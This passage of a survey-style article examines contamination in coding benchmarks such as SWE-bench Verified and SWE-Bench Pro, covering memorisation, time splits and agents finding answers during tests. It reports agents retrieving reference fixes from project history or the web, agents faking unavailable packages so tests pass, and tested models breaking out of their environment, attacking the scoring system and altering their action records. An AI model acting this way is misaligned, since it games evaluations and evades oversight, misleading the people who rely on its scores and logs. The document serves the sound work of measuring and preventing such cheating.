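Without exposure, the models chose correctly about 25 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised this by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and language. The gains were almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and were 2.8 to 5.6 points when he or she also changed the structure of the data or the API. A name like `edit_only` is a similar short fact, so rewording the Django issue would probably not stop a model from recalling it.

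These gains do not indicate how large the effect would be in ordinary tests. Singh repeated each training record 32 times, in two formats, and used the adapters at a reduced scale of 0.28 to 0.44. Singh also deliberately made it impossible to find the answer through skill, as a model can in a real repair task. The experiment is useful because it shows a causal effect that easier tasks or better programming cannot explain.

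Contamination is harder to define when the training data contain a different version of the same problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for such versions. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for about 76 per cent of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Developers' usual filters, which mostly look for matching text, caught few of them. Even combined, all the filters the researchers tried removed less than 1 per cent of the alternative versions of MBPP problems.

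The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MBPP problems, using either exact copies or equivalents in different words. They tested it on the original versions of both halves and on HumanEval. The scores are percentages:

| Training material | MBPP half used in training | Other MBPP half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
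| Equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The first row gives the model's score on MBPP before the researchers added anything. Exact copies helped almost entirely on the problems they contained, as would be expected from recall. Equivalents helped about as much on the other half, and more on HumanEval, which looks like ordinary learning from practice. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked answers in the training material, and part of the gain may also have come from those.

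On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, training on equivalents raised scores by about 20 points on both halves but did not help on a related test. Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the related test, which was too hard for it to show much. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that a higher score may reflect practice with one type of problem and may not carry over to others, though they do not conclude that progress on such tests is an illusion.

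These experiments show that exposure can raise scores, and that the effect depends on the number of copies in the training data, the length of the answer, the size of the model and the model's later training. But none of them involved contaminating a test of repairs to real projects, and the largest model had 31 billion weights, so they cannot be used to work out how many points to subtract from a leading model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

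### What a score can hide

A model with weak ability can score well because it recalls the answers, or because the tests are lenient. METR, which evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers to review fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four came from three projects that account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They would not have accepted many of the fixes. Maintainers may reject a working fix because it is badly written, so not all of these were wrong, but passing the tests does not mean that a fix is ready to use.

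Narrow tests, outdated knowledge of an API, or the tester's setup can also hide a model's real ability. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, computing environments and text limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and reported that scores improved significantly even though the models had not changed.

Replacing the test did not solve these problems. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. When OpenAI probed models for memorisation of this test, it had found fewer and milder signs, and no model had recited a complete fix. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives July 2026 as the date OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

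The reason was a second audit, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter picked out 286 tasks that might be faulty. AI agents examined them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the test. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the test. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken.

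Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements. Some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review.

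Lenient tests cannot explain all of the high scores. The engineers judged 24.7 per cent of the tasks broken mainly because of faults other than lenient tests. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most 75.3 per cent, but the best model scored 80.3 per cent. It must therefore have passed broken tasks making up at least 5 per cent of the test, or about 37 tasks, despite faults that should usually make a correct solution fail. As with SWE-bench Verified, this could be due to recall, good guesses or mistakes in the audit.

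Scores near the maximum also make it hard to tell how much better one model is than another. The commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* used SWE-bench Verified scores to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. The estimate was 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. But the calculation depends on the highest score a perfect programmer could reach, which nobody knows because of the faulty tasks. For that reason, the commenter had never published the method, and warned that without a known maximum the estimates "could really be anything".

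## Can an agent find the answer during the test?

An agent may be able to find the answer to a repair task during the test, even if the task is newer than the model's training data. The reference fix has to exist before a tester can set the task, and in an open-source project it is usually public by then.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats test-time leakage as a property of a single run. Contamination through training depends only on the test and the training data, but test-time leakage also depends on what the agent could access and what it did. The same task can therefore be clean for one tester and contaminated for another.

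### Where agents find answers

Sometimes an agent can find the answer in the test environment, because the tester restored the code to its state before the fix but did not delete the project's later history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages, in an environment with the full history. Before editing anything, the agent looked for the original fix and found a recorded change with the same correction. Deleting the later history doesn't always solve this, because when an old bug has returned, an earlier change may also contain the answer.

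An agent with internet access may find the fix on the project's public pages, or a copy of the test with its answers. It may also install a newer release of the library and read the corrected code there. Testers sometimes leave answers behind by accident. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, left the solution to a hacking challenge in a settings file and learned of the mistake when agents found it.

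### Why do estimates range from 0.1 to 63 per cent?

CAISI used a language model to search for cheating in the records of its earlier tests, and people checked each case of successful cheating it found. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in November 2025. Agents had looked up the solution and passed in at least 0.1 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified records and at least 0.3 per cent of those from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions.

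These percentages come from very few cases. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, with internet access to install software. In 2 of those 2,490 attempts, OpenAI's o3 passed after reading a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later project history, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the fix. On Cybench, GPT-5 used a published solution three times and o3 did so once. The figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

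Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, reports a far higher figure. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an AI auditor judged that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The auditor read the model's records on all 731 public tasks, run at its highest effort setting, Max. It saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent passed. Across all runs, the agent found the fix on the web in 57 per cent and in the project's history in 9 per cent.

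The two organisations count differently, but that explains little of the gap. CAISI's percentage is a share of all attempts by five models, while Cursor's is a share of one model's successes. CAISI's two cases would still be only 0.4 per cent of o3's attempts alone.

The model and its settings probably matter more. The newest model CAISI tested was GPT-5, from 2025. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test with more programming languages, restricting access lowered Opus 4.8's score by 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lowest effort settings and by 9.1 points at Max. Jain also notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping, and that Cursor's copies of the test environments predated a correction that removed later project history.

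The prompt can change how much a model gains from seeing a project's later history. In an Amazon study, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3.6 27B on SWE-Bench Pro with no internet access. It scored 49.7 per cent without the later history and 51.4 per cent with it. When the later history was present and the prompt told the model to inspect the project's history, it scored 66.8 per cent. A tester using the same model and tasks could therefore have measured a leak worth about 2 points or 17 points, depending on the prompt.

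Part of Cursor's figure may also come from mistakes by the AI auditor. CAISI had people confirm its cases, but Jain gives no error rate for the auditor's judgements.

### How much of the score comes from retrieval?

Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1 per cent, but would have scored about 32 per cent if it had failed every task whose fix it retrieved. When Cursor reran the test with the project history removed and most of the internet blocked, the model scored 73.0 per cent. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

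The first score corresponds to about 637 solved tasks, and the agent had retrieved the fix in about 401 of them. It solved about 103 fewer tasks in the restricted run. Even if all of those losses were among the 401, the agent still solved about 298 of them, or 74 per cent, when it could not look up the fix, so it had often retrieved an answer that it could produce without help. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked.

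The drop of 14.1 points is a better estimate of what retrieval added to the score than the 63 per cent figure, but it isn't exact. The restrictions also removed manuals and other legitimate help, which could make the drop too large. But agents could still download packages from approved sites, and a newer package may contain the fix. Some of the remaining successes may also come from fixes that the model learned in training.

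Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of project history more cleanly by turning off internet access, keeping the working code identical and removing only the later history. They tested 13 commercial models, and the table shows five of them. The last column counts tasks that a model solved after opening the exact change containing the fix, as a share of all tasks.

| Model | Score with later history (%) | Score without it (%) | Solved after opening the fix (%) |
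|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | 0.2 |

GPT-5.4 opened the fix on more tasks than it lost, so it could have solved some of them without seeing the fix. Opus 4.6 lost more than the last column accounts for, probably because an agent can learn the answer from other parts of the history, such as a later change to the same lines. Scores for the ten models other than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed by about 1 point or less, which is within the margin of error.

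*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. The environment setup code had removed later history from Python projects but not from the others. After the researchers corrected this, none of eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common in newer and more sophisticated models. Cursor's results support this for Claude, since Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro under the restrictions. But Gupta and colleagues measured a loss of 6.9 points for the same model on the same test, from project history alone. They also found that Qwen3-Coder Next, a weaker open-weight model, lost 14.4 points even though it was not prompted to look at the history. More capable agents may be better at finding answers, but whether they look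 seems to depend heavily on the model and its instructions.

### Finding the test itself online

Agents can also come across a published copy of the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three Perplexity search agents on three question-answering tests. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and looked among those pages for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The agents found copies for about 3.4 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many disciplines, and for between 1 and 4 per cent in the other two tests. In one case, an agent replaced its own answer with the one in the copy.

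The agents did better on the affected questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions may have been easier. The researchers therefore reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 per cent. Since so few questions were affected, the effect on a whole test would be at most about half a point.

That is small compared with the losses on repair tasks. This may be partly because the study counted only Hugging Face pages with the test's name in their address, so it missed other copies. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's previews. Answers to repair tasks are also easier to find, because the description often identifies the project and the bug, and the project publishes its own fixes.

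### Closing the test environment

Most testers now try to stop agents from finding the answer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, saw agents use both project history and the web to do this on SWE-Bench Pro. Its post *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how it hid the history and blocked GitHub's main addresses, and warns that more powerful models may find other ways. Agents can also still reach any copies of the fix on sites that aren't blocked.

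Zheng and colleagues (2026) also blocked a list of sites for their revised test, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. Dan and colleagues report that Zheng's team also hid files related to the tests and corrected 102 tasks that users and outside audits had identified as faulty. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers in each direction, so blocking the leaks almost certainly lowered the score. The net loss of 171 tasks would be 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

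In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Reflection AI and Scale AI, which had published the original test, released a more thorough revision called SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66 per cent of the original, about twice the share that OpenAI's audit estimated to be broken. The share is higher partly because it includes 223 tasks for which they changed only the grading files, often to stop unrelated tests from running.

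Another common fault, found in 141 tasks, was a hidden test that required something the instructions did not mention. The researchers left the hidden tests unchanged and rewrote the instructions where they could. They accepted a rewrite only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, solved the task from the new instructions.

The testers also closed the test environment. While an agent works, it can contact only the server that runs its model, and the project history no longer contains the fix. The testers now copy the agent's code changes into a fresh environment for grading. Previously, they graded the changes in the agent's own environment, where changes outside the project's code could affect the result. Some agents that could not download a package had made a fake version of it, and their solutions passed in their own environment but failed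 in the fresh one.

Before closing the network, the researchers checked how often Claude Opus 5 used it to reach sites that host code. It did so in 32 of 642 runs, or 5 per cent. By comparison, Cursor's auditor judged that Opus 4.8 Max had found the fix on the web in 57 per cent of runs. The set-ups differ, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is less inclined to look up answers, but it is further evidence that this tendency doesn't simply increase with capability.

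In the closed environment, Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the revised tasks, and the weakest system tested, which used Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2 per cent. Gupta and colleagues had found that Opus 5 solved 79.5 per cent of the original tasks. Comparing the two versions can't show how much leakage there was, because repairing faulty tasks raised scores while closing the environment could only have lowered them.

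The closed environment does not prevent recall either. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes were public before the models they tested and that a model may have memorised them in training. To rule out both recall and retrieval, a tester needs tasks newer than the model and a closed environment.

Even a closed environment can fail to contain a model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their environment and into other organisations' systems, according to Angulo and colleagues. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety settings for the test. It first said that the models had reached the answers, while an independent investigation found that they had attacked the scoring system. The models had also altered some of the records of their actions, so a tester can't rely on those records alone to show that the environment contained them.

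### When should a test allow looking things up?

Programmers look things up constantly, and an agent that finds an accepted fix for a user's problem may be right to use it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* accepts that full internet access may be necessary for some tasks, or the most realistic way to measure the best a model can do. In CAISI's records, agents mostly used the internet to install software, and on security tasks they also consulted manuals. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline but allow software installation and access to approved sites in its security tests.

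The argument against lookup on SWE-bench is that the tasks are meant to stand in for bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which have no fix to look up. A score can mislead even if the agent broke no rule. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions, and its *Background* defines cheating by what the tester meant to measure rather than by what the model understood.

Strict rules also have drawbacks. The tests in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) allow no web access, although some task descriptions link to pages or images that an agent might need. If the researchers could not block an agent's access to project history, they counted any success in which it used commands to read that history as a failure. Programmers read old changes to learn why code is written as it is, so this rule also penalises legitimate work.

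When software is newly released, a closed environment may remove the only source of facts that a model could not have learned in training. A tester who wants to measure programming ability can put the library and its manual in the environment and leave out the fix. Luo and colleagues made a similar compromise in their study of library upgrades, allowing access to documentation but not to the project's GitHub pages. Limiting web searches to pages from before the fix could also work in principle, but Han and colleagues' date filter relied on information that some pages lack.

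Letting agents search the web is easier to defend when no public answer exists. Jain prefers tests built from private code for this reason, and Cursor has a commercial interest in its own test of this kind, CursorBench. In such tests, agents can search the web as they would at work, provided the private fix is not in the test environment.

For public code, testers can report scores with and without access. Opus 4.8 Max produced a passing fix 87.1 per cent of the time when one was already available to it. Its score without access, 73.0 per cent, is a better guide to how it would do on a similar bug that nobody had fixed, although that score may still include fixes the model remembered from training.

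## What does a fall in scores after the cut-off prove?

The usual check for recall is a time split, which compares a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cut-off. Lower scores on the later tasks are good evidence of recall only if the two sets of tasks are otherwise alike, which is rare in tests of real software.

### Contest problems by date

Programming contests suit this method because their websites regularly publish new problems with exact dates. Huang and colleagues (2023) sorted problems from the site Codeforces by date and reported that GPT-4 did far worse on those published after September 2021, its training cut-off. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 52 models and three sites. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder, and plotted scores by the month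 each problem was released.

DeepSeek's coding model with 33 billion weights did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, which was shortly before the model came out. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems released from November 2023, around its cut-off. The DeepSeek model before post-training fell the most, from solving about 60 per cent of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 to almost none from September. Jain and colleagues inferred that these models had probably trained on the earlier problems. DeepSeek's developers had noticed high scores on the July and August contests and raised the same possibility.

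The evidence for contamination is fairly strong here. The two models' scores fell at different times, each close to the model's own cut-off, whereas harder problems would have lowered both at once. GPT-4 Turbo, whose April 2023 cut-off came before all the problems, showed no comparable drop. Contest problems also require little beyond a language's basic features, so unfamiliarity with new APIs is an unlikely cause. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level, which would fit if the training data contained LeetCode solutions but few from AtCoder.

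Some of the other evidence is weaker. Scores also dropped when models repaired faulty programs or predicted a program's output, but those tasks came from the same contest problems, so if later problems were harder, the tasks would be too. A third model, Codestral, solved 36.5 per cent of problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3 per cent of later ones. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the months, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 9 points, slightly more than the 8.2-point fall. The monthly plots are also imprecise, because there were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month.

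Claude 3 is a counterexample. Its cut-off was August 2023, so its training data could have included the first few months of problems, but its scores did not fall markedly after that date. The data may not have included those problems, or training on them may not have raised its scores.

A later test using contest problems, *InteractBench* (2026), also found no sudden drop for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But its plots show the average score on all problems from a given year onward, which can make a sudden drop look gradual. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the problems from each year from 2021 to 2024 and 40 per cent of those from 2025, with the same number of problems each year. The plotted averages would be 56, 55, 53, 50 and 40 per cent. The drop would seem to start in 2022 instead of 2025, and its largest step would be 10 percentage points instead of 20.

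### Collecting new repair tasks

Testing a model on repairs to a real project takes much more preparation than testing it on contest problems, because the tester has to install the project as it was on a particular date and get its tests to run. Two efforts automated this work in 2025.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, started with 2,609 popular Python projects and used SWE-bench's method to collect issues created since January 2024. An agent read each project's installation instructions, installed the software and tried to run the tests. The installer could see only packages released by the date of the code, since newer ones might not work with it. The researchers repeated SWE-bench's before-and-after tests several times and kept a task only if the results were consistent. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. An update in June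 2025 brought the total to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects, according to the SWE-bench-Live (2025) website, which also announced monthly updates.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at the cloud-computing company Nebius searched more widely for *SWE-rebench* (2025), starting with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 projects. A language model wrote the installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31 per cent of projects. This produced 21,336 tasks, from which the researchers selected 294 as a test. Every model uses the same simple agent program and attempts each task five times.

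Automation can collect recent tasks, but it doesn't ensure that they are fair. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified and used it to label the quality of each task. Its labels for whether a task's tests were fair matched the human reviewers' labels only 67 per cent of the time.

SWE-rebench records when each issue and pull request was created and compares these dates with the model's release date. The leaderboard marks a score in red as potentially contaminated if it includes any task older than the model. This rule is stricter than one based on the training cut-off. For example, the version of GPT-5.4 on the leaderboard dates from 5 March 2026, so the rule flags its score on tasks from February, even though its published cut-off is August 2025.

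### Scores on newer repair tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues compared 13 model configurations on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. These are five of them, with scores in per cent:

| Model | January | March–April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 26.7 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 21.7 | 21.3 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 19.1 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2 | 11.2 | +3.0 |
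| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.2 | 9.3 | +1.1 |

The researchers note that only GPT-4.1 had a noticeable decline. Recall is unlikely to be the reason, because OpenAI gave the model's cut-off as June 2024, before either set of tasks. The later tasks were not generally harder either, since the last three models in the table, all released before 2025, did slightly better on them.

Chance alone could explain GPT-4.1's fall. The published standard errors, 0.8 and 1.1 points, measure how much its score varied between five runs on the same tasks. They do not include the variation that comes from which bugs happened to be reported and fixed in those months. The pass@5 scores imply 117 tasks in January and 105 in the later set, which gives the fall a margin of error of about 10 points.

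In a copy of the SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) covering 57 tasks from February 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 58.5 per cent, up from 37.9 in January. A released model does not improve by 20 points in a month, so the tasks or the method must account for the rise. The leaderboard's operators had removed a limit of 80 steps per task and taken example solutions out of the prompt. For some tasks, they had also started to give models the names and signatures of functions that the hidden tests call. Comparing January's scores with February's would largely measure those changes.

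Zhang and colleagues used a single method to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the whole of SWE-bench-Live and compared its scores across periods. The model's training data end in November 2024, according to Anthropic. Its score stayed roughly level from early 2024 to early 2025, dipping slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and then recovering. If recall raised the scores on the earlier tasks, the effect was too small to see. With about 250 tasks per quarter, the margin of error on a difference between two quarters is about 7 points, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

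### Comparing an old test with a new one

The same agent and model solved 43.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25 per cent of those in SWE-bench-Live. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that models may be overfitted to the older test, so that they do better on its tasks than on similar ones elsewhere. Badertdinov and colleagues found a similar gap for DeepSeek-V3, which solved 39.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3 per cent of their own tasks from March and April 2025.

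However, the tests differ in more than their dates. OpenAI's reviewers had removed vague and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and nobody did this for SWE-bench-Live. Its tasks also require larger fixes, averaging 103 changed lines with a median of 24, while METR found an average of about 17 in its sample from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse on larger fixes. It solved 48 per cent of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, fewer than 10 per cent of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines, and none of those whose fix changed seven or more files.

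To check whether the choice of projects mattered, Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the 216 new tasks from eight projects that are also in SWE-bench. The model solved 22.96 per cent of these, compared with 18.89 per cent of tasks from other projects. They consider this suspicious because the other projects are smaller and should be easier to work on. But the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the model could do better on well-known projects because it is familiar with them, without recalling any fixes.

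Even those 216 tasks are a poor match for SWE-bench Verified. Nearly half of its tasks come from Django, which is not one of the eight projects. Most of the 216 come from Pylint, the plotting library Matplotlib and the documentation tool Sphinx. Some of the 24-point gap may still be due to recall, but these results are not enough to work out how much.

In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a survey of 242 studies, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) draw a similar conclusion. They advise against strictly comparing scores from different families of tests, but consider the relative ranking of models useful.

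### Other reasons for a fall

Even within a single test, later tasks may be harder, come from other projects or depend on newer APIs. These possible differences made the fall in scores in *RustEvo²* hard to interpret.

A model's knowledge also becomes less useful as time passes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this alone can produce a pattern that looks like contamination. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They divided each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its forecasts with those of a human crowd. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, so a simple before-and-after check would have flagged them as contaminated.

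Zhang and Stadie also proved that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. The score on tasks from before the cut-off combines what the model could achieve without recall with what recall added, and a time split measures only the total. If a model solves 60 per cent of the earlier tasks in a pass-or-fail test, recall could account for anything from none of those points to all 60. The score on later tasks narrows this range only when combined with an assumption about how the model would have done on the earlier tasks without recall.

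One such assumption is that skill and difficulty change gradually while recall stops at the cut-off. A sudden drop at exactly that date would then be due to recall. Zhang and Stadie looked for such drops in leading models and found one. They found no significant sign of leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious on the simple check. The method is harder to use when the stated cut-off is wrong or discussion of a fix spreads slowly, because either can blur the drop.

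### Why level scores do not rule out recall

If the developer states a cut-off earlier than the real one, a model may have seen the answers to tasks from both before and after the stated date, and score equally well on each set. A new task can also repeat older material, as when a new contest problem has an old solution. Spiesberger and colleagues found other versions of most Codeforces problems in one model's training data.

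Easier later tasks can also offset the loss of recall. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested models on bugs in LLVM, software that many programming languages use to turn source code into machine instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on bugs fixed after the models' release, and the researchers concluded that leakage had little effect. But they also note that the newer set may have contained few of the harder bugs. For one of the two agent programs, experts rejected every fix that had passed the tests, so a level or rising score for that program was not evidence that its fixes were correct.

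Whether scores fall after the cut-off also depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that eight leading models showed no decline after their cut-offs on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers. A decline did appear when the researchers removed words from the same papers and asked models to fill them in. The decline that Jain and colleagues had found on *LiveCodeBench* problems also disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

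The researchers conclude that a decline after the cut-off is a fragile sign of contamination. But the *LiveCodeBench* result may also support the inference that the decline came from contamination. Rewording could disrupt a model's memory of the earlier problems, but it should have made little difference if the later ones were simply harder. This argument depends on whether rewording lowered the scores on early problems or raised those on later ones.

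### Comparing two models across the same dates

A second model can help show whether the later tasks are harder. In an example with invented numbers, model A's cut-off falls between two periods, and model B's comes after both.

| Invented scores | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Model B | 62% | 52% | 10 points |

Model B's fall cannot be due to its cut-off, so it serves as an estimate of how much harder the later tasks are. Model A's excess fall is 15 − 10 = 5 points. To attribute those 5 points to recall, a tester has to assume the following:

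- Model A could have seen answers to the earlier tasks but not to the later ones, and neither model looked up answers during the test.
- Model B gained equally from exposure in both periods. The earlier fixes had more time to spread, so it may have gained more from those. Its fall would then overstate the change in difficulty, and the 5 points would be too low.
- Harder tasks cost both models the same number of points. This is plausible for two models that start 2 points apart, but a model that solves only 5 per cent of the tasks has little to lose.
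- The later tasks do not require facts that only model B has learned.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for new software. Model B was trained on later data, so it may know APIs that model A has never seen, and that difference could account for the entire excess fall. Zhang and Stadie recommend a comparison model that has seen neither set of answers. An older model would meet that condition and would not know the newer APIs either, but it is often weaker, and they warn that too weak a model can make leakage look larger than it is.

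The number of tasks is a further problem. If the four scores are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the excess fall is

1.96 × √((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.52 × 0.48) / n),

where n is the number of tasks in each period. With 100 tasks per period, the margin is about 19 points, so the result is consistent with anything from −14 to +24. In practice, both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. The table shows the margins for independent results and for a correlation of 0.5 between the models:

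| Tasks per period | Margin if independent | Margin with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 26 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 14 points |
| 430 | 9 points | 7 points |
| 1,500 | 5 points | 3.5 points |

SWE-rebench's February 2026 set had 57 tasks. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the operators have moved from small monthly sets to larger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. That is an improvement, but 110 tasks are still far too few to detect an excess fall of 5 points. Even if a tester split all 860 tasks in Nebius' *SWE-rebench leaderboard* dataset into two equal periods, a fall of that size would be within the margin of error.

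The 2025 SWE-rebench results show that an excess fall can arise without recall. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.4 points between the two sets of tasks, while the score of the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 rose by 2.8. The excess fall is 7.2 points, more than in the invented example, although both sets were newer than either model's training data.

Scores can fall by more than a fixed threshold by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a testing program that warns when scores before and after the cut-off differ by more than 5 points, but acknowledges having no evidence that this threshold detects exposure. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in both periods, and each period has 100 tasks, its score would fall by more than 5 points in over a fifth of comparisons.

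### Newly disclosed vulnerabilities

Software vulnerabilities have public identifiers, called CVEs, and publication dates, so they should also allow a time split. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) shows how little data this split may leave. In each test condition, only 16 results were for vulnerabilities published after the model's cut-off. These came from just three vulnerabilities, which several models and agent programs had attempted.

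The researchers therefore chose not to publish success rates for before and after the cut-off. Counting the same three vulnerabilities repeatedly would have made the evidence look stronger than it was, and they could not separate the effect of the date from differences in difficulty and affected systems. They also left out Kimi K2.5 because they could not find a cut-off date from its developer.

### Why clean tasks expire

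Once a task's answer is public, developers can include it in the next model's training data. Badertdinov and colleagues published their full collection, including the 294 test tasks, partly as training material for programming agents. SWE-rebench's batch from March to May 2026 was new to the models available that spring, but Anthropic gives June 2026 as the training cut-off for its current Claude models, so those models may have trained on the fixes for these tasks.

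Testers therefore have to keep collecting tasks and decide separately for each model which ones are new enough. Even a task published after a model's cut-off may not be new to it, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, a developer may have private access to material before its publication.

Jiang and colleagues recommend fixed tests for comparing methods under stable conditions and regularly updated tests for assessing the newest models. Updating tests by hand takes a lot of work, and collecting tasks automatically makes it harder to guarantee their quality. Regular updates also make progress harder to follow, because each generation of models is tested on different tasks. SWE-rebench has retired many older models from its leaderboard, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, already has no score for February 2026. Testers could keep a few older open-weight models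 in every batch as a reference. Their weights do not change, so a fall in their scores would suggest that the tasks or the testing method had changed.

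## Can recall be detected from a model's answers and probabilities?

A time split compares only scores, so it can't separate recall from changes in the tasks. Researchers have looked for more direct signs of recall by asking a model for details it shouldn't be able to work out (as OpenAI did in its 15-turn questioning), comparing its answers with the reference fix or with each other, and examining the probabilities it assigns to a text.

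### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the project's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of one file to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the reference fix.

The study compared SWE-bench Verified with 200 other SWE-bench tasks, 344 newer issues from three of the same projects, and about 155 issues from pandas (a library for data tables) and PyTorch, two projects that are not in SWE-bench. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two best models. The last two columns leave out issues that contain a file path or an import statement.

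| Tasks | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | o3, no path in issue | Opus 4, no path in issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
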